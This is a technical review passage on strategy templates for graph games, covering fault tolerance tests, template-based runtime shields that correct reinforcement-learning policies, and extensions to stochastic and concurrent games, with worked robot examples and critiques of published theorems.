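To find out how often a fault forces a new computation, Anand and colleagues ran PeSTel on more than 200 parity games from SYNTCOMP. In each game, they removed a randomly chosen percentage of the edges and checked the template for conflicts. Most of the games had no conflict even with 30 per cent of the edges missing. In the rest, conflicts affected only a small share of the vertices on average.

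This is a high level of tolerance, and a rough calculation suggests what it requires. Suppose each edge fails independently with probability 0.3, and a game has 100 system vertices with $k$ edges each, any one of which is enough to avoid a conflict. The probability of no conflict anywhere is

$$(1-0.3^k)^{100},$$

which is about 6 per cent for $k=3$ and 78 per cent for $k=5$. Games that usually survive such faults must therefore have few system vertices that can develop a conflict, or many alternatives at each of them. Some games may also be trivial. If the system player cannot win from any vertex, the template has no marks, and a fault can cause a conflict only by removing all the edges of some vertex. Anand and colleagues do not say how many of the games were of this kind.

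They also do not report how often the system player could still win after a conflict. The number of conflicting vertices does not reliably indicate this. For example, with the objective "$b$ only finitely often", losing $a\to g$ causes a conflict at one vertex of the delivery game, but the robot can no longer win from three of its five winning vertices. The experiment did not measure how much time the check saves compared with solving the game again.

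A real actuator failure rarely disables just one random edge. In *Context-triggered Abstraction-based Control Design* (2023), low-level feedback controllers carry out the moves of the game, and many of these moves may need the same motor. In their description of temporary faults, Anand and colleagues let $F$ contain all the edges that depend on vulnerable actuators, but in the experiment they chose edges without grouping them by actuator.

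Suppose the delivery robot's two routes to the desk, $a\to g$ and $c\to g$, both end in a ramp that it can climb only with a certain motor. If the motor fails, the robot loses both edges and can no longer guarantee any deliveries. A random choice of two of the robot's five edges has only a one in ten chance of picking this pair. Of the other nine pairs, only $\{a\to b,\ a\to g\}$ is as harmful, because losing it leaves the robot stuck at the bay. Losing $c\to a$ and $c\to g$ shrinks the winning region to $\{a,g\}$. After losing any of the other seven pairs, the robot can still win from all of $\{a,b,c,g\}$.

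Faults that share a cause can also be less harmful than random ones. If a broken steering motor removes the left turn at every junction, each junction loses only one edge. A template with another suitable edge at each junction then has no conflict, however large the total share of lost edges. Removing the same number of edges at random would probably take several from some junctions and none from others.

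A more realistic test would disable one actuator at a time on a game derived from a physical machine, then compare the winning regions before and after. Anand and colleagues left the connection to tools that produce such games for future work. In their 2026 paper on simultaneous moves, they again mention actuator faults as a use for templates, but their experiments cover combined objectives and adaptation to an opponent's behaviour.

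## Runtime shields built from templates

A learned policy can fail even when every action is available, because it uses them in the wrong proportions. Such a policy usually assigns a probability to each action. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues present strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields (STARs), which use a template to correct these probabilities at runtime, slightly at first and more strongly the longer the policy neglects an obligation.

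A STAR runs after training. It treats the policy as a black box and needs only the probabilities the policy outputs at each step. An engineer can therefore change the shield without retraining the policy.

### Removing the probabilities from the model

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. In each of finitely many states, the agent chooses an action, and the probabilities of the possible next states depend on the current state and the action. To compute a template, Anand and colleagues turn this process into a game graph. Each state becomes a system vertex, and each action available in a state becomes another vertex with an edge to every state that can follow. The graph does not include the probabilities.

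The designer chooses who moves at the action vertices. If the environment player does, the template is surely winning, meaning that every play satisfies the objective, however improbable its outcomes. If chance does, the template is almost surely winning, meaning that the play satisfies the objective with probability 1. Phalakarn and colleagues supplied the algorithm for the second case. In both cases, the program finally moves each mark from an edge to a state-action pair.

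The delivery game has this form at the corridor, where $b$ is the vertex for the action "take the corridor" in state $a$. Suppose the traffic is random and the robot exits at the desk with a fixed positive probability each time it enters the corridor. A robot that keeps entering the corridor then reaches the desk infinitely often with probability 1. The unsafe edge $c\to f$ alone is therefore an almost surely winning template for "$g$ infinitely often". A surely winning template also needs a live group, so the shield may have to interfere in more cases. The examples below use the surely winning template with the live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$.

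### The update rule

Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ in the current state. For each co-live action, the shield counts how often the agent has taken it in this state so far, and we write $n_a$ for this number. For each live group $H$, it counts the visits to sources of $H$ since the agent last took an action in $H$, written $n_H$. At every step, it gives each action the weight

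$$
\mu''(a)=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\
\mu(a)-\gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\
\mu(a)+\gamma\, n_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to the live group } H,\\
\mu(a) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The shield replaces negative weights by zero and divides all weights by their sum. It then removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold $\theta$ and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The agent draws its next action from the resulting distribution. The enforcement parameter $\gamma>0$ determines how fast the corrections grow.

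The rule fails if the policy puts all its probability on an unsafe action, because no positive weight remains. Anand and colleagues therefore assume the policy gives every action at least a small probability. The threshold $\theta$ must also be smaller than one divided by the number of actions. Otherwise the shield could remove every action, as it would with twenty equally likely actions and $\theta=0.05$.

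Suppose the delivery robot's policy takes the corridor from the bay with probability 0.9 and the direct lane with probability 0.1, and let $\theta=0.05$. When the group's counter stands at $n$, the lane has weight $0.1+\gamma n$ and the corridor still has weight 0.9. After division by the sum, the corridor's probability is

$$\frac{0.9}{1+\gamma n}.$$

This is at most 0.05 as soon as $\gamma n\ge 17$. The shield then removes the corridor, and the robot has to take the direct lane. This happens when the counter reaches 170 for $\gamma=0.1$, 34 for $\gamma=0.5$ and 17 for $\gamma=1$.

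Co-live actions run out faster. If $a\to b$ is co-live and its weight starts at 0.9, each trip through the corridor subtracts $\gamma$ from that weight. The robot can make at most nine trips with $\gamma=0.1$, two with $\gamma=0.5$ and one with $\gamma=1$, although the template allows any finite number of trips. Subtraction also avoids the problem in Phalakarn and colleagues' randomised extraction, where the weight of a co-live edge never reaches zero.

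### Interference when the goal is already met

If the traffic always lets the robot out at the desk, every trip through the corridor ends in a delivery and the policy needs no correction. But the counter still rises by one on every round, because the robot passes the source $a$ without taking an edge of the live group. The counter returns to zero only when the robot takes the direct lane.

The probability that the robot takes the corridor at least $n$ times before its next direct trip is

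$$\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{0.9}{1+\gamma k}.$$

Summing this over all $n\ge 1$ gives the average number of corridor trips before each direct trip. The table shows these averages, rounded, for $\theta=0.05$.

| $\gamma$ | Direct lane forced when counter reaches | Corridor trips per direct trip | Share of departures by direct lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | never | 9 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1,700 | 6.1 | 14% |
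| 0.1 | 170 | 3.1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 1 | 17 | 1.5 | 41% |

The shield almost never has to force the move. With $\gamma=1$, the probability that the counter reaches 17 after a reset is less than $10^{-15}$. The threshold matters because the guarantee covers every possible play, but the gradual reweighting causes nearly all of the interference. With $\gamma=0.1$, the robot takes the direct lane more than twice as often as its policy prescribes, although it would have delivered just as reliably without the shield.

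The template is at fault, not the update rule. With the alternative live group $\{c\to g\}$, the counter would stay at zero because the robot never visits the crossing in this traffic. With the exit gate $h$ and its larger live group, the robot would take $h\to a$ after every delivery, which would reset the counter before the robot returns to the bay. In other traffic, this remedy has a drawback only if the robot fails to deliver, and then the shield should intervene.

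For some liveness objectives, no correct shield can avoid all needless interference. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls a correct shield minimally interfering if it blocks or replaces an action only when that action would make the objective impossible to guarantee. For a Büchi objective, every move that stays in the winning region leaves the guarantee possible, so the shield may block only moves that leave the region. Under this restriction, it cannot stop the patrol robot from waiting at its dock forever.

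*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a correct shield as minimally correct for a class of agents if no other correct shield interferes less with any agent in the class. Such a shield does not interfere with any correct agent. If the class contains all agents, the patrol robot has no minimally correct shield, for the same reason that the two-vertex game has no maximal winning multi-strategy. Every correct shield must end the waiting at some point, so it also stops a correct robot that would have waited only once more.

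Anand and colleagues replace these all-or-nothing definitions with two measures of how far a shielded policy departs from the original, and show that both are small when $\gamma$ is small enough.

### Correctness

A shielded policy follows the template for any $\gamma>0$ and a suitable threshold, so it satisfies the objective from the winning region, surely or almost surely depending on the template. The proof is by cases on the marks. An unsafe action always has weight zero. The weight of a co-live action is negative after more than $1/\gamma$ uses, so the agent can take it only finitely often.

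For a live group, the probability of an action outside the group is at most $1/(1+\gamma n_H)$. Once the counter reaches

$$\frac{1/\theta-1}{\gamma},$$

this probability is no higher than $\theta$, and the shield removes the action. With $\theta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the agent has to use the group by the time the counter reaches 190, whatever the policy prefers. The 170 in the example is lower because that policy already gave the direct lane some probability.

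Fixed values of $\gamma$ and $\theta therefore bound every delay, although the template allows delays that grow forever. An agent without a shield has no such bound. If it takes the direct lane with probability 0.1 on each visit, it will eventually take the lane with probability 1, but it may make any finite number of corridor trips first.

### How close the shielded policy stays

The first measure compares the probabilities of finite histories. For every length $l$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, Anand and colleagues find values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ such that

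$$\Pr_{\text{shielded}}(\kappa)>\Pr_{\text{original}}(\kappa)-\varepsilon$$

for every history $\kappa$ of length $l$ that some winning play extends. No counter can exceed $l$ in the first $l$ steps, so a sufficiently small $\gamma$ changes each probability very little.

How small $\gamma$ has to be depends on $l$. In the traffic that always leads to the desk, the unshielded robot makes ten corridor trips in a row with probability 35%. The shield reduces this probability to 1% with $\gamma=0.1$, to 23% with $\gamma=0.01$ and to 33% with $\gamma=0.001$.

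The theorem as printed is too general. An unsafe action only gives the environment player a chance to win, but the proof assumes that a history containing one can never extend to a winning play. Suppose that when the robot is at the foot of the stairs, the staff may either carry it back to the bay or leave it where it is. If the template treats the staff as an adversary, $c\to f$ is unsafe, but the robot can still go down the stairs once, be carried back, and then deliver infinitely often. If the policy takes the stairs with probability 0.2, the shield lowers that probability to zero for every $\gamma$, and the inequality fails for small $\varepsilon$. The proof does cover histories without unsafe actions.

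The second measure averages the distance between the original and the shielded distributions over all steps. The distance at each step is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. A weight between 0 and $W$ can make interference count more after some histories than after others. If the template contains only live groups, then for any $\varepsilon>0$, small enough parameters keep the expected long-run average of this weighted distance below $\varepsilon$.

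The restriction to live groups is necessary. If the policy assigns probability 0.5 to an unsafe action every time the agent visits some state, the shield must shift half the probability each time, and lowering $\gamma$ cannot reduce that amount. Co-live actions cause the same problem once the agent has taken them as often as the shield allows.

The proof also gives a formula for the bound,

$$\tfrac12 W|A|^2\theta+\frac{W|A|\gamma}{(1-m)^2},$$

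where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $m$ is the highest probability below 1 with which the policy avoids a live group at one of its sources. If we remove the stairwell, give the robot two actions at each choice and set $W=1$ and $m=0.9$, this is $2\theta+200\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.01$ the bound exceeds 2, which is useless because the distance can never exceed 1. In the traffic that always leads to the desk, the actual distance averages only about 0.04 per visit to the bay. An engineer would therefore do better to choose $\gamma$ by simulation than from the formula.

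### Keeping the reward

A reinforcement learning policy has usually been optimised for a reward, and a shield that changes its actions may lower it. For discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive, Anand and colleagues show that the loss can be made as small as desired if the system player can win from every state. This is because almost all of the discounted reward comes from a finite initial part of the play, during which the shielded policy stays close to the original.

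An average reward gives all parts of the play equal weight, so this argument no longer works. The robot must be able to leave the places where it earns reward, visit the goal and come back. If these detours are rare enough, they barely lower the average. The theorem therefore also assumes that the whole graph is strongly connected, and it covers Büchi objectives.

For parity objectives, the system player must also be able to reach a state with a higher even priority from every state of odd priority, surely or almost surely depending on the kind of template. Anand and colleagues call a strongly connected component with this property "good". Templates for good components require only live groups.

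If a process has several good components, the shield can guide the agent into one of them but cannot identify the one with the highest reward, so the agent may satisfy the objective in a component where it earns little. Identifying the best component would require the reward function, which Anand and colleagues deliberately leave out to keep the shield independent of the training. If the system player cannot win from every state, they suggest training the policy with a safety shield that confines it to the winning region.

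They also concede that in good components, a policy that gives every action positive probability already satisfies the objective with probability 1 without a shield, because it keeps reaching every state of the component, whose highest priority is even. This requires that the probabilities not shrink towards zero over time, as they could for a policy with unlimited memory. The theorems about average reward thus apply exactly where the unshielded policy already wins with probability 1. There, a STAR can make visits to the goal more frequent and, with a surely winning template, limit the time between them in every play.

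### The frequency theorem

Since frequency is the main gain in these components, Anand and colleagues add a theorem about it. They define the frequency with which a play $\rho$ visits a set $T$ as

$$\mathrm{freq}(\rho,T)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\limsup_{l\to\infty}\frac{1}{l}\,\bigl|\{i\le l : \rho[i]\in T\}\bigr|,$$

where $Q$ is the set of states. For a Büchi objective with goal set $T$ and a surely winning template, the theorem states that, for every $\delta$ with $0<\delta\le 1$, some choice of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ makes the frequency at least $\delta$.

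This cannot be right for a process with more than one state. The share of steps spent in $T$ is at most 1, so the factor $1/|Q|$ caps the frequency at $1/|Q|$, which is 0.25 for four states.

Removing the factor does not rescue the theorem. In the delivery game, the robot returns to the bay after each visit to the desk, so it can be at the desk in at most half of the steps. The lower bound in the proof also goes wrong. It is

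$$\min\Bigl(1,\ \Bigl(\frac{\gamma}{1/\theta-1}\Bigr)^{n-1}\Bigr)$$

for $n$ live groups. The delivery game has one live group, which makes the exponent zero and the bound 1 for every $\gamma$.

The update rule also limits how much a larger $\gamma$ can help, because the counter is zero immediately after a reset and the robot then chooses with the original probabilities. Let $\gamma=20$ and $\theta=0.05$, and let the traffic always send the robot to the crossing. From the bay, the robot takes the direct lane with probability 0.1 and is back at the bay after two moves. Otherwise it takes the corridor, the counter rises to 1, and the shield forces $c\to g$ at the crossing, so the round takes four moves. The robot therefore delivers once every 3.8 moves on average, and increasing $\gamma$ further does not improve this.

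The counters do support a weaker theorem. For fixed $\gamma$ and $\theta$, each live group can go unused for only a bounded number of visits to its sources. Applying this bound inwards through the layers of the template gives a finite limit on the time between consecutive visits to the goal. Raising $\gamma$ lowers this limit until the counters cannot be any tighter. The frequency of visits to the goal therefore has a positive lower bound in every play, but how high the frequency can go depends on the graph and the policy.

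### FactoryBot and LunarLander

Anand and colleagues implemented STARs in a Python tool called MARG and tested it on a robot in a grid world, FactoryBot. They generated 383 square grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells and random walls. Some cells gave a positive reward, and others formed the goal set that the robot had to visit infinitely often. The distance between the reward and goal regions was 0.7 to 0.9 times the side length in 189 grids and 0.1 to 0.2 times the side length in the other 194.

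For each grid, they first found a policy that maximised the average reward and ignored the goal. They then ran the shielded robot for 100,000 steps from a random position and recorded its average reward and its visits to the goal. As a baseline, they modified the policy to take occasional random actions, which also brings the robot to the goal infinitely often with probability 1.

At similar average rewards, the robot with the STAR visited the goal much more often than the baseline robot. The baseline robot's visit frequency stayed very low because random actions mostly made it wander about the grid. With a STAR, a higher $\gamma$ led to more visits but a lower reward. Both effects were stronger in grids where the goal and the reward were far apart, because each visit kept the robot away from its reward for longer.

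The results show that directed detours are better than random ones, as expected. A harder baseline would follow the learned policy for a fixed number of steps, then follow an ordinary winning strategy until it reaches the goal, and then start again. This baseline also guarantees infinitely many visits, makes the detours as direct as the strategy allows, and lets the engineer set the frequency, all without a template. A comparison with it would show how much the gradual reweighting contributes.

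Anand and colleagues did not compare STARs with other shields because the tools for the two closest methods were not accessible. They also evaluated only Büchi objectives, so they did not test the counters for co-live actions.

The second benchmark, LunarLander, is a standard simulation of a spacecraft landing on the moon. Anand and colleagues trained a policy that landed safely but not necessarily on the landing pad, then used a STAR to make it land on the pad. A safety shield could have prevented crashes but would not have corrected a safe landing in the wrong place. As evidence, they provide recordings with and without the STAR, but no success rates.

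Anand and colleagues divided the lander's continuous space into a grid to obtain a finite game. The guarantee holds for the real system only if the grid represents it faithfully. For safety, the model has to include every movement that could happen, while for progress it may include only movements the lander can bring about. They leave it to future work to build models that meet both requirements and still allow interference to be measured.

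### Changing the shield at runtime

The parameter $\gamma$ appears only in the update rule, so an operator can change it at any step without computing a new template. A robot with a low battery can use a high $\gamma$ to reach its charging station quickly, then lower $\gamma$ again. Anand and colleagues call such runtime changes dynamic interference. For a policy trained on discounted reward, they suggest a very low $\gamma$ at the start, when the reward matters most, and a higher one later.

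The correctness theorem assumes a fixed $\gamma$, but it extends to a changing $\gamma$ that stays above some positive minimum, because the minimum still bounds every counter. Without a minimum, the guarantee can fail. For example, if the operator lowers $\gamma$ as fast as the counter rises, so that $\gamma n$ stays at 0.1, the corridor keeps a probability of about 82% and the shield never forces the direct lane.

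New objectives can also arrive while the agent is running. The shield combines the templates as before, and the guarantee continues if the agent is in the new winning region when the objective arrives. Suppose the warehouse closes the crossing and adds the objective "never $c$". A robot at the bay can comply by always taking the direct lane, but one already in the corridor may be too late, because the traffic can send it to the crossing on the next move. The winning region for deliveries without the crossing is $\{a,g\}$, which excludes $b$.

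Anand and colleagues point out that many mobile robots avoid this problem because they can retrace their path. If the new objectives concern only progress, such a robot can satisfy them from every safe position, so the winning region does not shrink. They designed the FactoryBot tests with added objectives to meet these conditions, so the tests do not show what happens when the objectives change while the robot is in a position from which it cannot satisfy the new ones.

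The counters cover the whole history by definition, so if the robot has already used the corridor a hundred times when $a\to b$ becomes co-live, the update rule with $\gamma=0.1$ blocks the corridor immediately. An engineer who wants a transition period can start the new counter at zero. This does not affect correctness, because neither co-live edges nor live groups restrict any finite beginning of a play.

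For actions that fail, whether for good or for a while, the shield relies on the usual fault handling for templates.

### Other ways to shield progress

Quantitative shields, which date from 2019, are the closest earlier method that Anand and colleagues discuss. The designer assigns one penalty to bad behaviour of the controlled system and another to each change the shield makes to a proposed action. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 balances the two. The shield comes from an optimal strategy in a game with random moves, in which the learned controller is the adversary. At runtime the shield is a table with one entry for each pair of state and proposed action. In traffic-light tests, such a shield also unblocked a junction where the controller had got stuck on one colour.

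This method finds a shield that minimizes the given costs, which a STAR is not designed to do. But the designer has to supply transition probabilities and fix $\lambda$ in advance, and has to solve the game again to change the balance. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) handles a changing environment by updating the model at runtime and computing a new quantitative shield at regular intervals. A STAR's game graph contains no probabilities, so a change in probabilities alone does not require a new template, but a new one is needed if an outcome that the graph excludes turns out to be possible.

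*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses that kind of surprise. It uses GR(1) specifications, in which the system must provide certain guarantees only if the environment meets certain assumptions. In one example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The specification assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, the old shield is no longer reliable. A program that learns logical rules from examples then weakens the assumption and, if no controller can satisfy the result, also weakens a guarantee.

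The shield of Georgescu and colleagues overrides an action only if it would break a safety rule or leave the winning region. They state that this keeps the liveness goals achievable but does not enforce them. In the delivery game, it would act only as the safety shield for "never $f$", so the learned policy would have to make the deliveries on its own. However, the shield can continue after the environment does something the model ruled out, whereas a STAR has no procedure for repairing its graph.

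Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, also adjust probabilities at runtime, but they mix complete strategies instead of correcting a learned policy. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot must keep visiting every room, assuming that every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut, an ordinary winning strategy may abandon all the rooms, because it guarantees nothing once the assumption fails. Their robot should still clean the rooms it can reach.

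Before the robot starts, Krishna and colleagues' program computes one strategy for each possible set of doors that keep opening. At runtime, a monitor for each door estimates how likely the door is to keep opening forever. No finite observation can settle this, but if the gaps between openings have some upper limit, known or not, the estimate converges to the correct answer. At each step, the robot picks a strategy at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that the robot almost surely settles on the best strategy for the doors that do keep opening. In their benchmarks, this took at most a few hundred steps. The number of stored strategies doubles with each additional assumption.

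The monitors measure what the environment does, while a STAR's counters measure only what the agent has left undone, so a STAR pushes the delivery robot towards the direct lane even when the corridor always leads to the desk. But the convergence proof requires an environment that does not react to the robot. The set of doors that keep opening must not depend on the robot's strategy, provided that the robot does not block them, and the time a door takes to reopen must not keep growing. Krishna and colleagues consider a door that opens while the robot is far away and shuts whenever it arrives unrealistic, and want to exclude it. The guarantee of a surely winning STAR covers such a door, as long as the game graph includes the door's moves and the robot starts in the winning region.

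## Random, simultaneous, quantitative and multi-agent games

Unsafe edges, co-live edges and live groups fit games in which the players take turns, nothing happens by chance, the winner depends only on which vertices and edges recur, and the other player is an adversary. Dropping any of these assumptions changes what the conditions mean or how a program has to compute them.

### Chance vertices

In a stochastic game, some vertices belong to neither player, and the token leaves them along a random edge. Phalakarn and colleagues construct templates for almost-sure winning, which means winning with probability 1 against every environment strategy. The templates cover safety, reachability (visit a set at least once), Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives.

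Phalakarn and colleagues define a template as winning if every path from the winning region that satisfies the template also satisfies the objective. This definition is too strict when moves can be random. Suppose chance chooses at a vertex $r$ between staying and moving to $t$, and the objective is to reach $t$. The token reaches $t$ with probability 1. But the system player owns no edges, so every template allows the path that stays at $r$ forever, and no template is winning. Their correctness proofs rely on a weaker, sensible property, that a strategy which satisfies the template with probability 1 also satisfies the objective with probability 1.

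To compute live groups, Phalakarn and colleagues keep the layers around the goal but change the universal attractor. It now contains the vertices from which the token reaches the target with probability 1 whatever the players do. They can add a chance vertex if one of its edges leads into the current set and none leads to a vertex from which the token might never reach the target.

Suppose chance owns the corridor $b$ in the five-vertex game, and the objective is "$g$ infinitely often". After we delete $f$, the corridor joins the attractor of $g$ immediately, followed by the bay $a$ and then the crossing $c$, so no live group is needed. But the printed algorithm computes the layers on the whole graph, including the edge $c\to f$ it has just prohibited. Then $c$ cannot join, so $b$ cannot either, and the algorithm returns the unnecessary live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$. A program should delete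 the prohibited edges first.

The reachability algorithm marks too many edges. It marks every system edge between two winning vertices outside the universal attractor as co-live, so that the play cannot stay there forever. If the factory robot on the six-cell grid has to reach $B_3$, every move from $A_1$, $A_2$ and $B_1$ is co-live, and the only unmarked moves towards the goal are the last ones, from $A_3$ and $B_2$. The robot can still follow the template, because it needs each co-live move only finitely many times, but the conflict test fails and the rotating strategy has no move left at $A_1$, $A_2$ and $B_1$. Leaving the edges that lead to an earlier layer unmarked would solve this.

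For co-Büchi objectives, the algorithm of Phalakarn and colleagues can miss part of the winning region. It computes one safe core and the vertices from which the system player can almost surely reach it, and returns these as the whole region. The puddle game is a counterexample, even though it has no chance vertices. The staff can leave the robot in the aisle $r$ forever or push it through the puddle $k$ to the dock $p$, and the robot must eventually stay out of the puddle. The core is $\{p\}$, and the algorithm finds only $k$ and $p$. It misses $r$ because the staff can keep the robot away from the dock, even though the robot wins if they do.

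In this game the template still happens to win from $r$, but a small change makes it fail. If the staff send the robot to a side passage $s$ instead of leaving it in the aisle, the robot can return to the aisle directly or through a second puddle. It wins by always returning directly, but the algorithm puts no marks on vertices outside the region it has found, so the template also lets the robot drive through the second puddle forever. The parity algorithm makes several passes and does not have this problem.

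### Removing chance from a parity game

For parity objectives, Phalakarn and colleagues use a 2003 reduction by Chatterjee, Jurdziński and Henzinger. It replaces each chance vertex with a gadget, a small group of vertices that belong to the two players. In a game with priorities 1 and 2, the gadget for a chance vertex of priority 1 lets the environment player either choose the next vertex, in which case the play passes through an extra vertex of priority 2, or leave the choice to the system player.

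An environment player that chooses unlucky outcomes forever therefore visits priority 2 infinitely often and loses. This matches chance, which takes every edge infinitely often with probability 1 if the token keeps coming back. But if one unlucky outcome traps the system player for good, a single visit to priority 2 does not help that player. Gadgets for vertices with other priorities offer more options of the same kind.

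The program computes a template for the resulting game without chance and deletes all marks on edges inside the gadgets. In the delivery game with the random corridor, this gives the live group $\{a\to g,\ c\to g\}$. The Büchi algorithm needs no live group for the same objective, so the parity template is stricter than necessary.

In games where the smallest recurring priority decides the winner, a chance vertex of priority $p$ adds $p+\lceil p/2\rceil+2$ vertices. A game with $n$ vertices and priorities up to $d$ therefore grows to $O(nd)$ vertices, but its highest priority stays the same. With the bound for ordinary parity templates, the whole computation takes $(nd)^{d+O(1)}$ time. The 2024 conference paper contains proofs but no experiments.

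### Reinforcing live edges

The randomised extraction of Phalakarn and colleagues also multiplies the weight of a live-group edge by $\beta\ge 1$ each time the controller takes that edge, so that the play moves toward the goal more often.

This is harmful when two live groups share a source. Consider the robot that has to keep returning to two desks from one junction, with one live group for each desk. Both edges start with weight 1. Let $\beta=2$. After the first trip, the edge to the chosen desk has weight 2, then 4, then 8, as long as the robot keeps choosing it. The probability that it never visits the other desk is

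$$\prod_{k\ge1}\frac{2^k}{2^k+1}\approx 0.42 .$$

If the robot does switch, the same thing can happen again, with at least a fixed positive probability each time. The robot therefore settles on one desk with probability 1 and fails the other objective. With $\beta=1$, the weights of the two edges stay equal, so this does not happen.

### Winning with positive probability

*Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends the work to positive winning, again for all five objectives. Positive winning requires only that the objective hold with a probability above zero. In these games, the system player can win positively exactly from the vertices where the environment player cannot almost surely prevent the objective.

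Positive winning does not combine as easily, because a conflict-free combination of templates does not guarantee positive winning for the objectives taken together. Two events with probability 1 also occur together with probability 1, but two events with positive probability may exclude each other. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the left desk or the right desk, each with probability 1/2, and the robot stays there forever. The robot wins positively for "reach the left desk" and for "reach the right desk". It has no choices, so the empty template is winning for each objective, and combining the two templates creates no conflict, but the robot never reaches both desks.

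### Simultaneous moves

In a concurrent game, both players choose actions simultaneously, and their actions together determine the next state. Anand and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two robots on a square of four cells, two white and two green. In each round, each robot moves clockwise or anticlockwise, and the controlled robot must reach a green cell alone. It succeeds if the robots start at opposite white corners and move in the same direction, or start in the same white cell and move in different directions.

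No deterministic strategy guarantees success, because the other robot can always choose the direction that prevents it. If the controlled robot tosses a coin to choose, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Whether a move makes progress depends on what the other player does in the same round, so the conditions have to restrict probabilities instead of single edges.

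Safety templates change the least. An action is unsafe if the opponent has a simultaneous action that would take the play out of the winning region, and the template requires unsafe actions to have probability zero. Anand and colleagues prove that these templates are maximally permissive.

The template requires the probabilities of co-live actions to have a finite sum over all visits to a recurring state. Probabilities of $1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$ satisfy this, but $1/2,1/3,1/4,\dots$ do not.

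A live group becomes a set $U$ of states together with a list $H(v)$ of action sets for each state $v$. For every action of the opponent, the list contains the set of the player's own actions that make progress against it. Write $\pi_i(\gamma)$ for the probability that the strategy gives to the action set $\gamma$ at step $i$, when the play is in state $v_i$. If the play visits $U$ infinitely often, the strategy must satisfy

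$$\sum_{i:\,v_i\in U}\ \min_{\gamma\in H(v_i)}\pi_i(\gamma)=\infty .$$

The minimum protects the player against the opponent's best reply. Positive probabilities are not enough; their sum must be infinite. If the controlled robot gives one direction the probabilities $1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$ on successive attempts, and the other robot always makes this direction the only successful one, the controlled robot has a 29% chance of never succeeding. With $1/2,1/3,1/4,\dots$, it succeeds with probability 1.

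If a strategy is deterministic, all its probabilities are 0 or 1, so each sum counts how many times the strategy takes an action. The sum is then infinite if the strategy takes the action infinitely often and finite otherwise, as in the original conditions.

### Büchi and co-Büchi with simultaneous moves

The Büchi algorithm again builds layers around the goal. A state joins the next layer if some mixture of actions keeps the play in the winning region and, whatever the opponent does, reaches the previous layers with positive probability. Every strategy that follows the resulting template wins almost surely. As in the turn-based case, the templates are not maximally permissive.

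In turn-based games, a co-Büchi template needs only unsafe and co-live edges, but with simultaneous moves it also needs live groups. In the grid example, suppose the robot must eventually stay in the state where it is alone in a green cell. The template must mark the moves out of this state as co-live, but the robot also has to reach the state. Giving up a wrong direction elsewhere cannot ensure this, because which direction is wrong depends on the opponent's choice.

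Anand and colleagues state that their algorithms always return conflict-free templates, but the printed co-Büchi algorithm does not return one on the puddle game. For each action of the staff in the aisle $r$, it requires robot actions that lead towards the dock. If the staff leave the robot where it is, no such action exists, so the required set is empty and has probability zero, and the sum stays at zero. If the staff leave the robot in the aisle forever, the robot meets its objective but violates the template, and no strategy follows the template from $r$. The turn-based algorithm treats the aisle as a second safe core and requires nothing there.

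The player extracts a strategy from a conflict-free template by giving a fixed positive probability to each action that is neither unsafe nor co-live. This strategy needs no memory because the player randomizes over these actions instead of rotating through them. Two templates can also be combined, and if the combination is conflict-free, it is winning for both objectives from the intersection of the two winning regions.

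The combination is stricter than Anand and colleagues say. They claim that a strategy follows the combined template exactly when it follows both parts. But their definition merges the lists $H(v)$, so the minimum ranges over the requirements of both objectives at the same visit. A robot that alternates deterministically between two desks follows both templates, but at each visit to the junction it gives one of the desks probability zero, so the combined sum is zero. A robot that tosses a coin at the junction follows the combined template. Merging the lists therefore excludes some winning strategies, without admitting any losing ones.

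### Why parity is harder

ConSTel, the tool Anand and colleagues built, handles Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, which correspond to parity objectives with two priorities. A small game constructed for this report shows why templates of this form do not extend directly to three priorities.

A robot stands at a gate where a forklift may cross. In each round, the robot goes or waits, and the forklift crosses or stands still.

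| | Forklift stands still | Forklift crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | delivery | collision |
| Robot waits | robot stays at the gate | delivery, because the forklift takes the parcel along |

The robot returns to the gate after a delivery or a collision. It must deliver infinitely often and collide only finitely often, so the gate has priority 1, a delivery has priority 2 and a collision has priority 3.

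With a memoryless strategy, the robot goes with some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0$, the forklift stands still forever and the robot never delivers. If $\varepsilon>0$, the forklift always crosses, and the robot collides infinitely often with probability 1. The robot does better by counting its deliveries and going with probability $1/2^{k+1}$ after $k$ of them. This probability stays constant until the next delivery, so the robot delivers again with probability 1. The expected number of collisions between the $k$th delivery and the next is at most $1/(2^{k+1}-1)$. These bounds add up to about 1.6 over the whole play, so the robot wins almost surely.

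Every conflict-free template has a memoryless strategy that follows it, and every memoryless strategy loses in this game, so no conflict-free template of this form is winning. A parity template for concurrent games would need conditions that depend on the history, or a way to extract strategies with unlimited memory.

### Tests with ConSTel

Anand and colleagues found no large collection of concurrent games, so they converted 171 turn-based games from the SYNTCOMP competition by merging each system move with the next environment move. They point out that the converted games no longer describe the same interaction as the originals. ConSTel was noticeably slower than PeSTel was on turn-based games. They attribute this to the use of Python and to concurrent games being harder.

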